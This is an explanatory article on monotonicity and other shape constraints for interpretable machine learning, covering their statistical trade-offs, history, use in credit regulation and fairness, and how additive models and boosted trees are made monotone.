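# Monotonicity and other constraints on function classes for interpretable machine learning

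## What does it mean to constrain a model's function class?

In machine learning, a model is a function that takes in numbers and returns a prediction. A learning algorithm picks this function from a set of candidates, called the function class, which the system's builder chooses, knowingly or not. Constraining the function class means excluding some candidates before training starts. People do this to get better predictions from small datasets, to satisfy a regulator, or to make models easier to understand. If every remaining candidate behaves in some orderly way, then people know the chosen model does too, regardless of the training data. A common constraint of this kind is monotonicity, which allows the output to move in only one direction as an input rises.

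A hotel chain, for example, may want to estimate how likely a room is to sell at a given price on a given day of the week. Other things equal, guests prefer a cheaper room, so predicted demand ought to fall as the price rises. The blog post *Monotonicity constraints in machine learning* describes how a model may instead predict that, on Tuesdays, guests would rather pay $110 than $100. This implausible prediction comes from noise and from confounding, where a third factor affects both price and demand. If the hotel charged $110 on the Tuesdays when a conference was in town, its records will show fuller nights at $110 than at $100.

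The same thing happens with real data. Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, trained models to predict whether a law student would pass the bar exam from an undergraduate grade average and a score on the LSAT, the law school admission test. Their neural network (layers of simple units with adjustable weights) gave a student with an LSAT score of 15 a more favourable prediction for a grade average of 2.7 than for one of 3.5. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, also penalised some students for better results. Although there were 19,064 training examples, some combinations of grades and scores were rare, and the models had little data to learn from there. Test accuracy did not reveal the problem, because it was 94.89% for the network and 94.80% for the trees, close to the 94.97% for a simpler model that could not penalise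 a higher grade or score.

### Inputs, classes and training

Each number that goes into a model is an input, or feature. Write the inputs for one case as x = (x₁, …, x_D) and the model's output as f(x). The function class, F, might be all straight lines, or all decision trees with at most three levels, or all neural networks of a certain size. Training is then a search. For each candidate f in F there is an average error on the training examples, and the algorithm looks for the candidate with the lowest. (For large classes it usually has to settle for a good candidate, since an exhaustive search would take too long.)

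Suppose the hotel chain allows only straight lines, so that demand is a + b × price. Training chooses a and b, but the fitted model is always a straight line, however noisy the data. That line can still wrongly slope upward if the data include enough conference Tuesdays. A monotonicity constraint instead lets the curve bend as much as the data suggest, as long as predicted demand never rises with price.

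### Monotonicity

A function f is non-decreasing in input j if raising x_j, while every other input stays the same, never lowers the output. In symbols, for every x and every δ > 0,

f(x₁, …, x_j + δ, …, x_D) ≥ f(x₁, …, x_j, …, x_D).

If the inequality is reversed, f is non-increasing, which is what the hotel wants for price. Where f has a slope, the first condition means the slope is never negative, so f can still be flat in places.

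This definition covers every x, including combinations of inputs that never occurred in the data, so a test on past bookings cannot establish that a model satisfies it. It also compares only cases that differ in a single input, so it doesn't determine how average predictions vary with that input. Expensive nights differ from cheap nights in many ways besides price, and a model that is non-increasing in price can still predict higher average demand for the expensive ones. Wang and Gupta make the corresponding point about group averages and trace it to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every subgroup can reverse when the subgroups are combined.

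Most applications need only partial monotonicity, which constrains some inputs and leaves the others free. Day of the week has no natural direction, so the hotel would constrain only price. In XGBoost, a popular library for boosted trees, the user specifies these constraints as a list with one entry per input. According to XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints*, (0, −1) leaves the first input free and makes the output non-increasing in the second. Other shape constraints, such as convexity, also shrink the function class.

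### What a smaller class gains and loses

The standard argument against always using the largest class available splits a model's error on new cases into two parts. The approximation error is the error of the best model in the class, and the estimation error is how much the trained model's error exceeds that. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, apply this split to interpretability by treating the interpretable models as a subset of a larger class.

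Removing candidates can never reduce the approximation error, since the best member of a subset cannot be better than the best member of the full set. Estimation error, however, tends to fall. Dziugaite and colleagues show that, for an algorithm that minimises training error, the estimation error is at most twice the largest gap, over all candidates, between error on the training data and error on new cases. Dropping candidates cannot widen that gap. *DISSOLVR* (2026), a paper on predicting how well substances dissolve, shows that the monotone members of a class of tree ensembles can fit pure noise no better than the full class can. These results give worst-case limits and do not guarantee that a particular constrained model will have the lower estimation error.

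Whether a constraint lowers total error depends largely on the amount of data. With far more examples than the unconstrained class needs, estimation error is already small, so any rise in approximation error makes total error worse. With fewer examples, the constraint may reduce estimation error by more than it raises approximation error.

An early example comes from *Monotonic Networks* (Sill, 1997), which used data on 196 corporate bonds, each with ten financial ratios and a Standard & Poor's rating on a 16-step scale. Sill trained three kinds of model on 150 of the bonds and tested them on the other 46, repeating this over 200 random splits.

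| Model | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 3.45 | 4.09 |
| Neural network, 2 hidden units | 1.83 | 4.22 |
| Neural network, 6 hidden units | 0.87 | 5.57 |
| Neural network, 6 hidden units, early stopping | 2.14 | 3.77 |
| Monotonic network, 5 groups of 5 planes | 2.44 | 3.43 |

A linear model is monotone in every input, so the class of monotone functions is larger than the linear class but smaller than the class a flexible network can express. The linear class looks too small for predicting bond ratings. The six-unit network fits the training bonds almost four times as closely as the linear model but does much worse on new ones. Early stopping, which ends training when error on held-out data is lowest, removes most of this extra error, but the monotonic network still does better. These results come from one small dataset that suits the monotonic network, because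 ratings plausibly do rise with a firm's financial strength.

Choosing a function class involves a trade-off between accuracy and how much a reader can know about a model before inspecting it. If every function in the class has a property, a reader can rely on the trained model having it too. Larger classes have fewer such shared properties, so a reader knows almost nothing in advance about a model from a very flexible class.

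### Readable by design, or explained afterwards

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, base their account of the field on constraints. Their first principle is that an interpretable model "obeys a domain-specific set of constraints" that makes it, its predictions or the data easier for people to understand. They write training as minimizing error subject to a hard constraint, with an added penalty that discourages less readable models without banning them. Their examples of constraints include monotonicity, sparsity (the use of few inputs), and the choice of a decision tree or a particular network design. The appropriate constraints vary by domain. A sparse model of medical records may be easy to read, but a classifier that judged photographs from a handful of pixels would not be useful.

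Constraining a model's function class is interpretability by design. The alternative is post hoc explanation, which leaves the model as it is and uses a separate method to describe it. Two well-known methods, LIME and SHAP, approximate how the inputs contributed to a prediction. Sudjianto and Zhang (2021), in *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models*, warn that banks may find such explanations hard to defend before regulators. Because the explanation is separate from the model, it can also be inaccurate. Rudin and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a proprietary score that influences bail, parole and sentencing decisions in the United States. By their account, journalists at ProPublica built an approximation to COMPAS in which race was an important variable, and wrongly inferred that it was important in COMPAS itself. Outsiders cannot see the COMPAS formula, and Rudin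 and colleagues add that how it depends on race remains unclear.

Post hoc methods let people study an opaque model without giving up any of its predictive performance, as Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. Researchers dispute how much performance a readable model would give up. Rudin and colleagues deny that there is any general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, in part because people who can read a model can find and fix mistakes in its data. The analysis by Dziugaite and colleagues is compatible with that view, but equally with a real loss of accuracy on a particular problem.

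Lipton's more basic complaint is that "interpretable" refers to several different properties, and that authors rarely state which one they mean. A model is simulatable if a person could work through the entire calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether it provably reaches a unique solution. Post hoc interpretability, by contrast, may reveal nothing about how the model works. A model can have some of these properties without the others. A linear model with thousands of inputs is not simulatable, and Lipton suggests that a compact neural network could be more transparent.

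Strictly, monotonicity provides none of them. A monotone ensemble of a thousand trees is far too big to work through by hand, and its individual trees need not mean anything. The constraint guarantees only the direction of each constrained input's effect, and even that can be useless to a reader who doesn't know what the input measures. Sill's monotone network predicted well on bond data, but the Wall Street firm that donated the data never disclosed what the ten input ratios were. Sill therefore took the directions from the signs of the fitted linear model.

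### The form in which a person meets the model

One function can appear in many forms. Dziugaite and colleagues discuss rules made of three alternatives, each a list of conditions that must all hold: answer yes if everything on list A is true, or everything on list B, or everything on list C. With five conditions per list, a person can take this in at a glance. The same rule has an equivalent form as a long chain of requirements, each demanding at least one condition from a triple that draws on A, B and C. That makes 125 requirements. The two forms agree on every input, and only one of them is pleasant to read. (Awkwardly, the long form is the one that algorithms can learn efficiently. Finding the short form is computationally hard, under standard assumptions.)

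A view is the equation, graph, table, picture or list of reasons through which a person sees a model. The function class determines what is true of every model that training could return, but a fact about the model helps readers only if the view lets them see it.

Sudjianto and Zhang's scorecard for model designs rates monotonicity separately from how directly a person can plot the effect of each input. One of their own neural network designs earns four stars out of four for plotting and two for monotonicity. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025), Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues say that the field still has no agreed definition of interpretability, and they propose one that depends on the user. A model is interpretable to a given user, under a given translation, if translating its output into the user's terms always gives the same answer the user would reach by reasoning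 from the translated inputs. A model with 100 yes-or-no inputs has 2¹⁰⁰ possible cases, too many to check one by one, so some knowledge of the function class has to replace the check. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) shows that the function class also matters for feature visualisation, which produces images that strongly activate part of a network. Depending on the class, a person can learn either everything about a function from the images or hardly anything.

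### From pooled averages to boosted trees

Monotone models predate machine learning as a practical discipline. *An Empirical Distribution Function for Sampling with Incomplete Information* (Ayer, Brunk and colleagues, 1955) estimates a series of probabilities known to be in descending order, as in a biological assay where the response weakens from one dose to the next. The observed frequencies may not follow that order. Suppose that ten trials at each of four doses give 8, 3, 5 and 1 successes. The middle pair is out of order, so the method pools it into 8 successes in 20 trials, and the estimates become 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. Pooling continues until no violations remain. Ayer and colleagues proved that the result is the maximum likelihood estimate, the set of probabilities in the required order that makes the data most probable. Statisticians now call the general technique isotonic regression.

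Several people found it at about the same time. In *Isotone Optimization in R*, de Leeuw, Hornik and Mair (2009) recount that when Constance van Eeden defended a dissertation on the problem in Amsterdam in 1958, her supervisor remarked in his speech that an American professor had published just before her. Papers by Bartholomew and Miles in 1959 were another independent discovery.

Researchers began applying monotonicity constraints to neural networks in the 1990s. According to *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025), the oldest and simplest method is Archer and Wang's from 1993, which controls the signs of a network's weights. Sill and Abu-Mostafa then added a penalty for violating monotonicity, which enforced it only approximately. Sill's monotonic network of 1997 enforced it exactly. Sill believed it was the first model in the academic literature to do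 so, apparently unaware of Archer and Wang's work. Researchers are still proposing new designs, and *MonoCon* (2025) cites several from 2023 and 2024.

For tabular data, the monotonicity constraint is now a routine software setting. XGBoost and LightGBM offer it for boosted trees, as does scikit-learn, a general-purpose Python library (scikit-learn, *Monotonic Constraints*). TensorFlow Lattice offers it for lattices, which are lookup tables with interpolation between the entries. Since version 3.4.0, XGBoost has also supported the constraint for trees that predict several quantities at once, applying the same rule separately to each output (XGBoost, *Monotonic Constraints*). Credit scoring is a natural application, and *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) compares boosted models with and without the constraint on five public credit datasets, using three libraries.

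## What do monotonicity and other shape constraints tell a reader?

A lender can use the monotonicity setting in XGBoost to ensure that predicted risk never falls as missed payments rise. The lender then knows, before training begins, that missing one more payment will not make any applicant look safer. Other shape constraints support similar conclusions.

The table below lists common shape constraints. Its slope formulas follow *Using Shape Constraints for Improving Symbolic Regression Models* (Haider, de Franca and colleagues, 2021), a paper on fitting equations to measurements of physical systems. The slope of f in input j is ∂f/∂x_j, and ∂²f/∂x_j² is the rate at which that slope changes. Where a row mentions only x_j, all other inputs stay fixed.

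| Constraint | Formula | Everyday example | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | ∂f/∂x_j ≥ 0 | A taxi fare and the distance | Raising the input never lowers the output |
| Convexity | ∂²f/∂x_j² ≥ 0 | A car's braking distance and its speed | Each extra unit adds at least as much as the one before |
| Diminishing returns | ∂f/∂x_j > 0, ∂²f/∂x_j² < 0, and the slope approaches 0 as x_j grows | An exam mark and hours of revision | Each extra unit helps, but less than the one before |
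| Unimodality | f never rises along any straight line leading away from its peak | The benefit of a medicine and its dose | Moving further from the best point never helps |
| Bounded slope (Lipschitz) | f(x) − f(x′) ≤ L × distance(x, x′) for all x and x′ | Height along a road with a maximum gradient | Similar cases get similar outputs |
| Bounded output | l ≤ f(x) ≤ u | A parcel's weight is never negative | No prediction falls outside the range |
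| Additivity | f(x) = α + f₁(x₁) + … + f_D(x_D) | An itemised bill | A change in one input adds the same amount whatever the others are |
| Sparsity | f depends on at most k inputs | Body mass index uses only height and weight | All but k inputs have no effect |

Some of these constraints guarantee less than their names suggest. A convex curve can fall and then rise, as a household's energy use does between a cold day and a hot one, so convexity does not fix a direction. Diminishing returns, as defined in the table and in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?* (Chen and Ye, 2023), does not imply a ceiling, since the logarithm meets all three conditions and still grows without limit. Additivity applies to the model's score, which many classifiers then convert into a probability. The same rise in score moves a probability of 50% much further than one of 95%. A reader who knows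 only that a sparse model uses at most five inputs still has to find out which ones.

Unimodality suits cases where too much and too little are both bad. *Global Optimization Networks* (Zhao, Louidor and colleagues, 2022) gives the examples of choosing a patient's dose of thyroid medicine and deciding how many copies of a book to print. Monotonicity would be wrong for either. The paper also shows that a concave function (one whose slope never increases) is unimodal if it has a maximum. The reverse is false, because a bell curve has one peak but is not concave in its tails.

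### Comparing two inputs

Monotonicity in each input separately doesn't settle which input should count for more. Chen and Ye add constraints that do. Let a be the more important input and b the less important one, with every other input fixed. For every c > 0, the constraint is

f(a, b + c) ≤ f(a + c, b).

Strong pairwise monotonicity imposes this at every a and b. Weak pairwise monotonicity imposes it only where a = b.

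Late payments illustrate the weak version. A recent late payment should usually count for more than an old one, so for a borrower with one of each, another recent one should raise the predicted risk of default at least as much as another old one. But for a borrower with five recent late payments and no old ones, a sixth recent one might add little, while a first old one would reveal a longer history of trouble. The strong version would still require the recent one to raise the predicted risk at least as much. Chen and Ye reserve the strong version for cases such as felonies and misdemeanours, where they consider an additional felony more serious whatever the rest of the record. A reader can then conclude that replacing a misdemeanour with a felony never lowers a person's predicted risk.

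Gupta, Louidor and colleagues (2020) proposed the strong version, which they call dominance, in *Multidimensional Shape Constraints*. They also discuss pairs of inputs in which one indicates how far to trust the other. For example, a restaurant's average rating should affect its score more if the average comes from a thousand reviews than from three.

Chen and Ye construct an example to show why data alone may not produce the right comparison. Suppose a lender counts payments more than 60 days late (long delays) and payments 30 to 59 days late (short delays). The true risk of default is 0.3 after one long delay and 0.4 after two, and 0.2 after one short delay and 0.3 after two. Nobody in the data has one of each. An additive model can fit the data perfectly, but it must then predict 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 for a borrower with one long and one short delay, which is worse than the 0.4 for two long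 ones. That borrower could improve their score by leaving the more recent bill unpaid for another month. If borrowers learn to do this, the combination stays rare and the mistake may never show up in later data.

Constraints can also conflict. In an additive model, strong pairwise monotonicity requires the curve for a to be at least as steep at every point as the curve for b is at its steepest. If a has diminishing returns, its slope eventually approaches zero, so b's curve has to be flat everywhere and short delays would have no effect. Chen and Ye avoid this by giving up additivity for these inputs and fitting one joint function to them.

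They tested this by predicting which defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend. An additive neural network without constraints gave three past felonies a contribution of 0.37, against 0.65 for one felony and one misdemeanour. With only the weak constraint, two felonies still counted for less than one felony and one misdemeanour, 0.37 against 0.50. With the strong constraint, two felonies counted for slightly more, as intended, 0.54 against 0.53. Error rates for all the models, including an ordinary neural network, were between 33.5% and 34.3%, so accuracy gives little reason to choose among them. Chen and Ye defend the constraint on grounds of justice, but the model predicts reoffending, and a more serious crime is not necessarily a better predictor of another crime.

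### What monotonicity leaves open

Suppose two models compute scholarship scores from 0 to 1, using a grade average and a test result that also run from 0 to 1. Model A averages the two inputs. Model B adds them and gives 0 if the total is below 1, 0.5 if it is at least 1 but below 2, and 1 if it is 2. Both models are monotone in both inputs, and they give the same scores at all four corners of the input range.

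| Grade | Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.5 |

Under either model, an applicant knows that a better grade cannot hurt, but not how much it will help. Raising the grade from 0.4 to 0.6 always adds 0.1 in model A. In model B it adds nothing if the test result is 0, and half the scale if the test result is 0.5. So monotonicity does not determine the size of an effect, the position of any thresholds, or whether the effect of one input depends on another (an interaction). Even knowing the four corner scores does not narrow down the score at a point inside the range, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Additivity would exclude model B, and so would any limit on the slope, because model B jumps.

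Monotonicity also does not show that an input causes the outcome. A model that predicts fire damage from the number of fire engines sent might well be increasing in that number, since bigger fires get more engines, but sending fewer engines would not reduce the damage.

Even when an effect is causal, people can seldom change one input at a time. A borrower who pays off a debt from savings reduces both. If the model's score falls with debt and rises with savings, monotonicity in each doesn't determine whether the score will rise or fall overall. A pairwise constraint may determine this, provided the two inputs are in comparable units.

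### Reasons for a refused loan

People being scored can use the direction of a feature's effect to work out what to change. Suppose that, other things equal, a credit score is 700 with no debt, 620 with $10,000 of debt and 680 with $20,000. An applicant who owes $10,000 would score higher by owing either nothing or $20,000. A practitioner in a regulated field raised this problem in *Monotone models*, a discussion that Garve started on the GitHub page of InterpretML, a library for additive models. Lenders have to explain refusals in plain language, and a U-shaped effect could lead them to tell someone that their debt was both too high and too low. If the score can only fall as debt rises, a lender would never have to tell an applicant that their debt was too low.

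In the United States, the duty to explain comes from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* gives a lender 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. A lender that refuses credit must either state specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. The reasons must include the principal ones, and saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

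The law does not, however, require the lender to state a direction. According to the official interpretation in CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". A lender with a U-shaped model could therefore comply by giving "total debt" as the reason, but this would do little to help an applicant decide whether to repay. If the model were monotone in total debt, an applicant who knew the direction could tell from the same notice which way to change the debt.

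The interpretation also says that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender scored, and that more than four are unlikely to help. One method it accepts is to pick the factors on which the applicant's score falls furthest below the average among people who only just qualified. This is easy with an additive model, which has a separate score for each input. If inputs interact, the lender first needs a way to divide the total score among them.

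These rules remain in place despite considerable change around them. On May 12, 2025, the CFPB withdrew two circulars on refusal notices that dealt with complex algorithms and AI, including *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024), according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. Amendments to Regulation B took effect on July 21, 2026, and The Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB’s Regulation B Amendments* (2026) reports that two organisations have sued to overturn them. The core changes listed in The National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* concern discrimination claims, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programs, not the reasons for refusal.

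Banks also follow guidance on model risk, the danger of losses from faulty or misused models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies on April 17, replaced guidance from 2011. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative and agentic AI. It mentions "interpretability measures" as one practical way to assess whether a model's design is sound, but it sets no enforceable standards. Neither this guidance nor the rule on refusal notices requires a lender to use a monotone model, though a lender may find one much easier to defend.

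### Ethical norms as constraints

Wang and Gupta argue that the direction of some monotonicity constraints is a matter of ethics. They propose that a model should not penalise good attributes, such as a higher grade or an earlier payment, and that it should favour the less fortunate when all else is equal. Each principle becomes a monotonicity constraint on the relevant input. They call this approach deontological because it imposes a rule on how the model treats each individual. By contrast, most work on fairness in machine learning is consequentialist and looks at average outcomes for groups.

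Wang and Gupta also used records of 30,000 credit card users in Taiwan. Their models were additive, with a piecewise-linear curve for each input. Only 122 training examples were three or more months overdue, and the unconstrained model fit noise in this small group. It predicted a lower risk of default for people five or six months behind than for people two or three months behind. The monotonicity constraint removed this reversal. In a model with two inputs, test accuracy barely changed, from 81.55% to 81.60%. With all 24 inputs and six constraints, it fell from 82.02% to 80.86%. Wang and Gupta attribute the fall to randomness in the sample, since training accuracy hardly changed. They may be right, but the gap is about 70 people in a test set of 6,000, which is a large difference to attribute to chance.

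Wang and Gupta also tested constraints meant to favour the less fortunate, using data on 619,327 projects from DonorsChoose, a website where teachers ask for donations. The task was to predict which projects the site would class as "exciting", a label that depends partly on whether a project was fully funded. They required the score to be non-decreasing in a school's poverty level and in the number of students who would benefit. With all 28 inputs, the constraints did not change how well the models ranked projects. The AUC was 0.746 either way (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

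The largest amount by which any less poor group of schools had a higher selection rate than a poorer group fell from 0.75 to 0.26 percentage points. This is an improvement, though the original gap was already small.

Simpson's paradox means that a rule about individuals cannot guarantee such results for groups, but Wang and Gupta prove a limit on the disparity. Suppose a college's admission score is never negative and never favours a richer student over a poorer one with the same hours of extracurricular activities. For each number of hours, divide the share of richer students who do that many by the share of poorer students who do, and let C be the largest of these ratios. Then the richer group's average score is at most C times the poorer group's. To see why, first give each richer student the score of a poorer student with the same hours, which cannot lower the average. Then reweight those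 scores to match the poorer students' hours, which lowers the average by a factor of at most C. The guarantee is useful if C is 1.2, but almost worthless if the groups' hours differ so much that C is 50.

The main objection is that someone has to choose the norm. Wang and Gupta accept that reasonable ethical positions conflict, and that using test scores to allocate opportunities is itself contentious. Their medical examples include giving priority to sicker patients and to those who have waited longer. A model can be monotone in both severity and waiting time, but when one patient is sicker and another has waited longer, the constraints do not determine who goes first. That depends on the sizes of the two effects, which the model learns from the training data unless someone makes a further ethical choice.

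Test accuracy cannot determine which norm a model should follow. In an illustration by Wang and Gupta, a model learns to score résumés from past ratings that discriminated against older candidates, so it gives lower scores to people with long experience. A constraint that forbids this could reduce accuracy on test data containing the same discrimination. But it makes the norm explicit in one line that people outside the project can understand and dispute.

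### Where constraints come from

Physics is usually the most reliable source of shape constraints. Haider and colleagues report from earlier work that equations fitted without such constraints are highly likely to behave in unexpected ways, even when the data contain no noise. They also find that constraints improve predictions outside the range of the training data. But a physical law may hold only over a certain range, and Haider and colleagues specify a range for each variable in their constraints. Water gets denser as it warms from 0°C to 4°C and less dense after that, so a constraint that density decreases with temperature would be correct for a hot-water tank but wrong for a pond in winter.

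Law and official policy can settle the direction of a constraint. Wang and Gupta cite the American policy of giving sicker patients a higher score for organ transplants. A model built to apply that policy should score sicker patients higher, regardless of past decisions. The direction is certain only while the policy lasts, and regulators sometimes withdraw official documents. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the main regulator of national banks, rescinded the handbook booklet that Chen and Ye had cited on model risk, along with 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

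Expert judgement is most valuable when data are scarce. Chen and Ye studied 299 patients with heart failure, and their unconstrained additive model treated high blood pressure and diabetes as good for survival. They then constrained the model to treat both conditions, and anaemia, as more harmful than smoking. An expert can be right about the direction of an effect but still be guessing about its rank. The claim that high blood pressure is harmful is much easier to believe than the claim that it always outweighs smoking.

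In the discussion that Garve started, the developers of InterpretML recommend imposing monotonicity during training only for investigation, or when the user is completely sure that the underlying relationship is monotone, as in a physical system. Otherwise they prefer to edit the fitted curve afterwards, partly because a pattern that the constraint rules out for one input can reappear through correlated inputs.

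Data are the weakest basis for choosing the direction of a monotonicity constraint. Sill used them to choose directions for his bond ratios, and InterpretML's developers posted code that can choose a direction by checking whether the fitted curve mostly rises or falls. This can smooth out noise, but it cannot correct a bias in the data. In the hotel example, the conference Tuesdays could lead the code to choose a rising curve for demand against price, and then force the whole curve to rise.

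## How are additive models, tree ensembles and lookup tables made monotone?

Suppose a lender requires that predicted risk never fall as missed payments rise. The training algorithm has to enforce this for every possible applicant, and it does so by imposing a finite list of conditions on the model's parameters. Any model that meets the conditions is monotone. Ideally, every monotone model in the class would also meet them. If some don't, the algorithm may have to reject an accurate model even though it is monotone.

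*Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (Gupta, Cotter and colleagues, 2015) sorts earlier methods into four groups. Some restrict the function class and some repair a model after training. Others penalise violations of monotonicity during training, which makes violations rarer but usually can't rule them out. The rest replace the training outcomes with similar values that are already in order, as isotonic regression does. Several newer methods also use isotonic regression as a component.

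### Isotonic regression and monotone splines

Isotonic regression is simplest with a single input. Ayer and colleagues used it for probabilities, but it works for any numerical outcome. In the version that scikit-learn's *Isotonic regression* describes, each observation i has an input x_i, an outcome y_i and a positive weight w_i. The task is to choose fitted values ŷ_i that minimise

Σ w_i (y_i − ŷ_i)², subject to ŷ_i ≤ ŷ_j whenever x_i ≤ x_j.

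The pooling method from the dose example, now known as the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, solves this problem exactly. Suppose five equally weighted observations, in order of their inputs, have the outcomes 1, 4, 3, 2 and 5. The algorithm works from left to right and averages adjacent values whenever one is lower than the one before it.

| Next outcome | What the algorithm does | Fitted values so far |
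|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps it | 1 |
| 4 | Keeps it, since 4 is above 1 | 1, 4 |
| 3 | Averages 4 and 3 | 1, 3.5, 3.5 |
| 2 | Averages 4, 3 and 2 | 1, 3, 3, 3 |
| 5 | Keeps it, since 5 is above 3 | 1, 3, 3, 3, 5 |

After each averaging step, the algorithm also has to compare the new average with the value to its left. If the first outcome had been 3.2, it would have exceeded the pooled value of 3, and the algorithm would have merged all four observations at 3.05.

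The fit in the table has a total squared error of 2. Sorting the outcomes into 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 also gives a rising sequence, but with an error of 8. Replacing each outcome with the highest one so far gives 1, 4, 4, 4, 5, with an error of 5.

The best fit must give the second and third observations the same value, because their outcomes, 4 and 3, are in the wrong order. If it gave the second a lower value than the third, one of the two could be moved slightly to reduce the error without upsetting the order. A second value below 4 could be raised. If the second value were 4 or more, the third would be above 4 and could be lowered. The shared value with the smallest squared error is the group's mean, or its weighted mean if the weights are unequal. For example, if outcomes of 4, 3 and 2 were pooled and the 2 stood for four cases, the pooled value would be 2.5.

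For a new input that lies between two observations, scikit-learn interpolates. Halfway between the first observation and the second, the prediction would be 2.

With one input, the running time of isotonic regression grows in proportion to the number of observations. Several inputs make the problem much harder, because many pairs of cases have no order. For example, if one applicant has more debt but fewer missed payments than another, neither ranks above the other. Gupta and colleagues put the general running time at about the fourth power of the number of observations, so ten times as much data could take 10,000 times as long. The largest dataset in the isotonic regression study they list had 100,000 observations but only two inputs.

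An isotonic fit also tends to have flat stretches with abrupt climbs between them, which is implausible for something like the effect of a drug's dose. Monotone splines are a smooth alternative. One common type adds up building blocks called I-splines, each of which climbs smoothly from 0 to 1 over one part of the input's range and is flat everywhere else. The fitted curve is

f(x) = a + b₁I₁(x) + … + b_K I_K(x), with every b_k ≥ 0.

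Each block is non-decreasing, so a sum of blocks with non-negative coefficients is too. Another approach, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to Shively and colleagues, is to write the curve as a + ∫₀ˣ e^(b + u(t)) dt. The exponential is always positive, so the curve rises whatever function u is fitted to the data.

### Additive models

An additive model's score is a sum of curves, one for each input. Raising x₁ while holding the other inputs fixed changes only the value of the first curve, f₁, so the model is non-decreasing in x₁ exactly when f₁ is. Each curve can therefore be constrained separately without excluding any monotone additive model. The same condition works for a classifier's probability, because the function that converts the score to a probability is increasing.

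InterpretML's additive models are called explainable boosting machines. Training builds each component curve from a large number of very small trees. According to the R documentation page *ebm*, a tree has at most two leaves by default, so it splits the input once and adds a single step to the curve. There are two ways to make such a curve monotone.

One way to make these models monotone is to constrain the fitting so that the algorithm rejects any step in the wrong direction. A function built only from upward steps never decreases, and in principle any increasing step function can be built this way.

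The other is to let training produce whatever curve it likes and then repair the result with isotonic regression. InterpretML's developers posted code for this in the discussion that Garve started. It treats the height of the curve in each bin (a small range of input values) as the outcome, and the number of training examples in that bin as the weight. Suppose a credit model has this curve for missed payments:

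| Missed payments | Applicants | Fitted curve | Repaired curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| 1 | 300 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 60 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 3 or more | 40 | 0.20 | 0.38 |

The last two bins are out of order, and their weighted mean is (60 × 0.50 + 40 × 0.20) / 100 = 0.38. Another participant in the discussion had run into a problem when modelling gas use from the weather. When a curve takes a large step the wrong way, there is no obvious basis for a smoothing method to lower the left side or raise the right. Weights resolve this by making the side with less data move further.

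InterpretML now has a built-in function for the repair. In the example on its *Interpretable Regression* page, a single line of code makes a fitted model non-decreasing in median income. Isotonic regression finds the monotone curve closest to the old one but doesn't adjust the other curves, which might have fitted the data better if the constraint had been applied during training.

Garve tried a third approach, a prototype that fits each constrained input with isotonic regression and each of the others with a shallow decision tree. Boosting adds up the fits from many rounds, and the constrained curves stay monotone because a sum of rising curves also rises. Garve warned that the prototype was inefficient and not well tested.

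#### When pairs of inputs interact

Many additive models also include some functions of two inputs, and these can break the guarantee. Take a model with two inputs between 0 and 1 and the score

x₁ − 2x₁x₂.

The component curve for x₁ is a rising straight line, so a repair function that checked only this curve would leave it unchanged. But the slope of the whole score in x₁ is 1 − 2x₂, which is 0.6 when x₂ is 0.2 and −0.8 when x₂ is 0.9, so the score can still fall as x₁ rises. InterpretML's developers acknowledged this problem when they posted their code, and suggested that the function might warn users about it.

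The simplest remedy is to keep constrained inputs out of the pair terms, which InterpretML supports with a setting that excludes chosen pairs. Requiring every pair term to be monotone would also work, but it is stricter than necessary. For example, the pair term −0.5x₁x₂ decreases in x₁ when x₂ is positive, but the sum x₁ − 0.5x₁x₂ is non-decreasing in x₁ for every x₂ between 0 and 1.

A modeller can also use a library for larger trees, such as LightGBM, which has a setting that controls which inputs may appear together in one branch. If each branch can involve at most two inputs, the ensemble is a sum of functions of one or two inputs. Turning on the monotonicity constraint as well makes every tree, and therefore their sum, monotone in the constrained inputs.

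### Why ordered splits are not enough in a tree

Trees with several splits are harder to constrain. A tree uses a series of thresholds to sort each case into a leaf, which holds a value. Verifying that a finished tree is monotone requires comparing its leaves in pairs. Gupta and colleagues describe several early attempts to grow monotone trees, including pruning branches that violate monotonicity and penalising splits that would violate it. Another method trained many trees on random subsets of the data and selected one that happened to be monotone. They compare this method to bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it until it is in order.

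Boosting libraries enforce monotonicity as they grow each tree. If every tree is non-decreasing in an input, so is their sum. At each split on a constrained input, the algorithm compares the values of the two new branches and rejects the split if they are in the wrong order.

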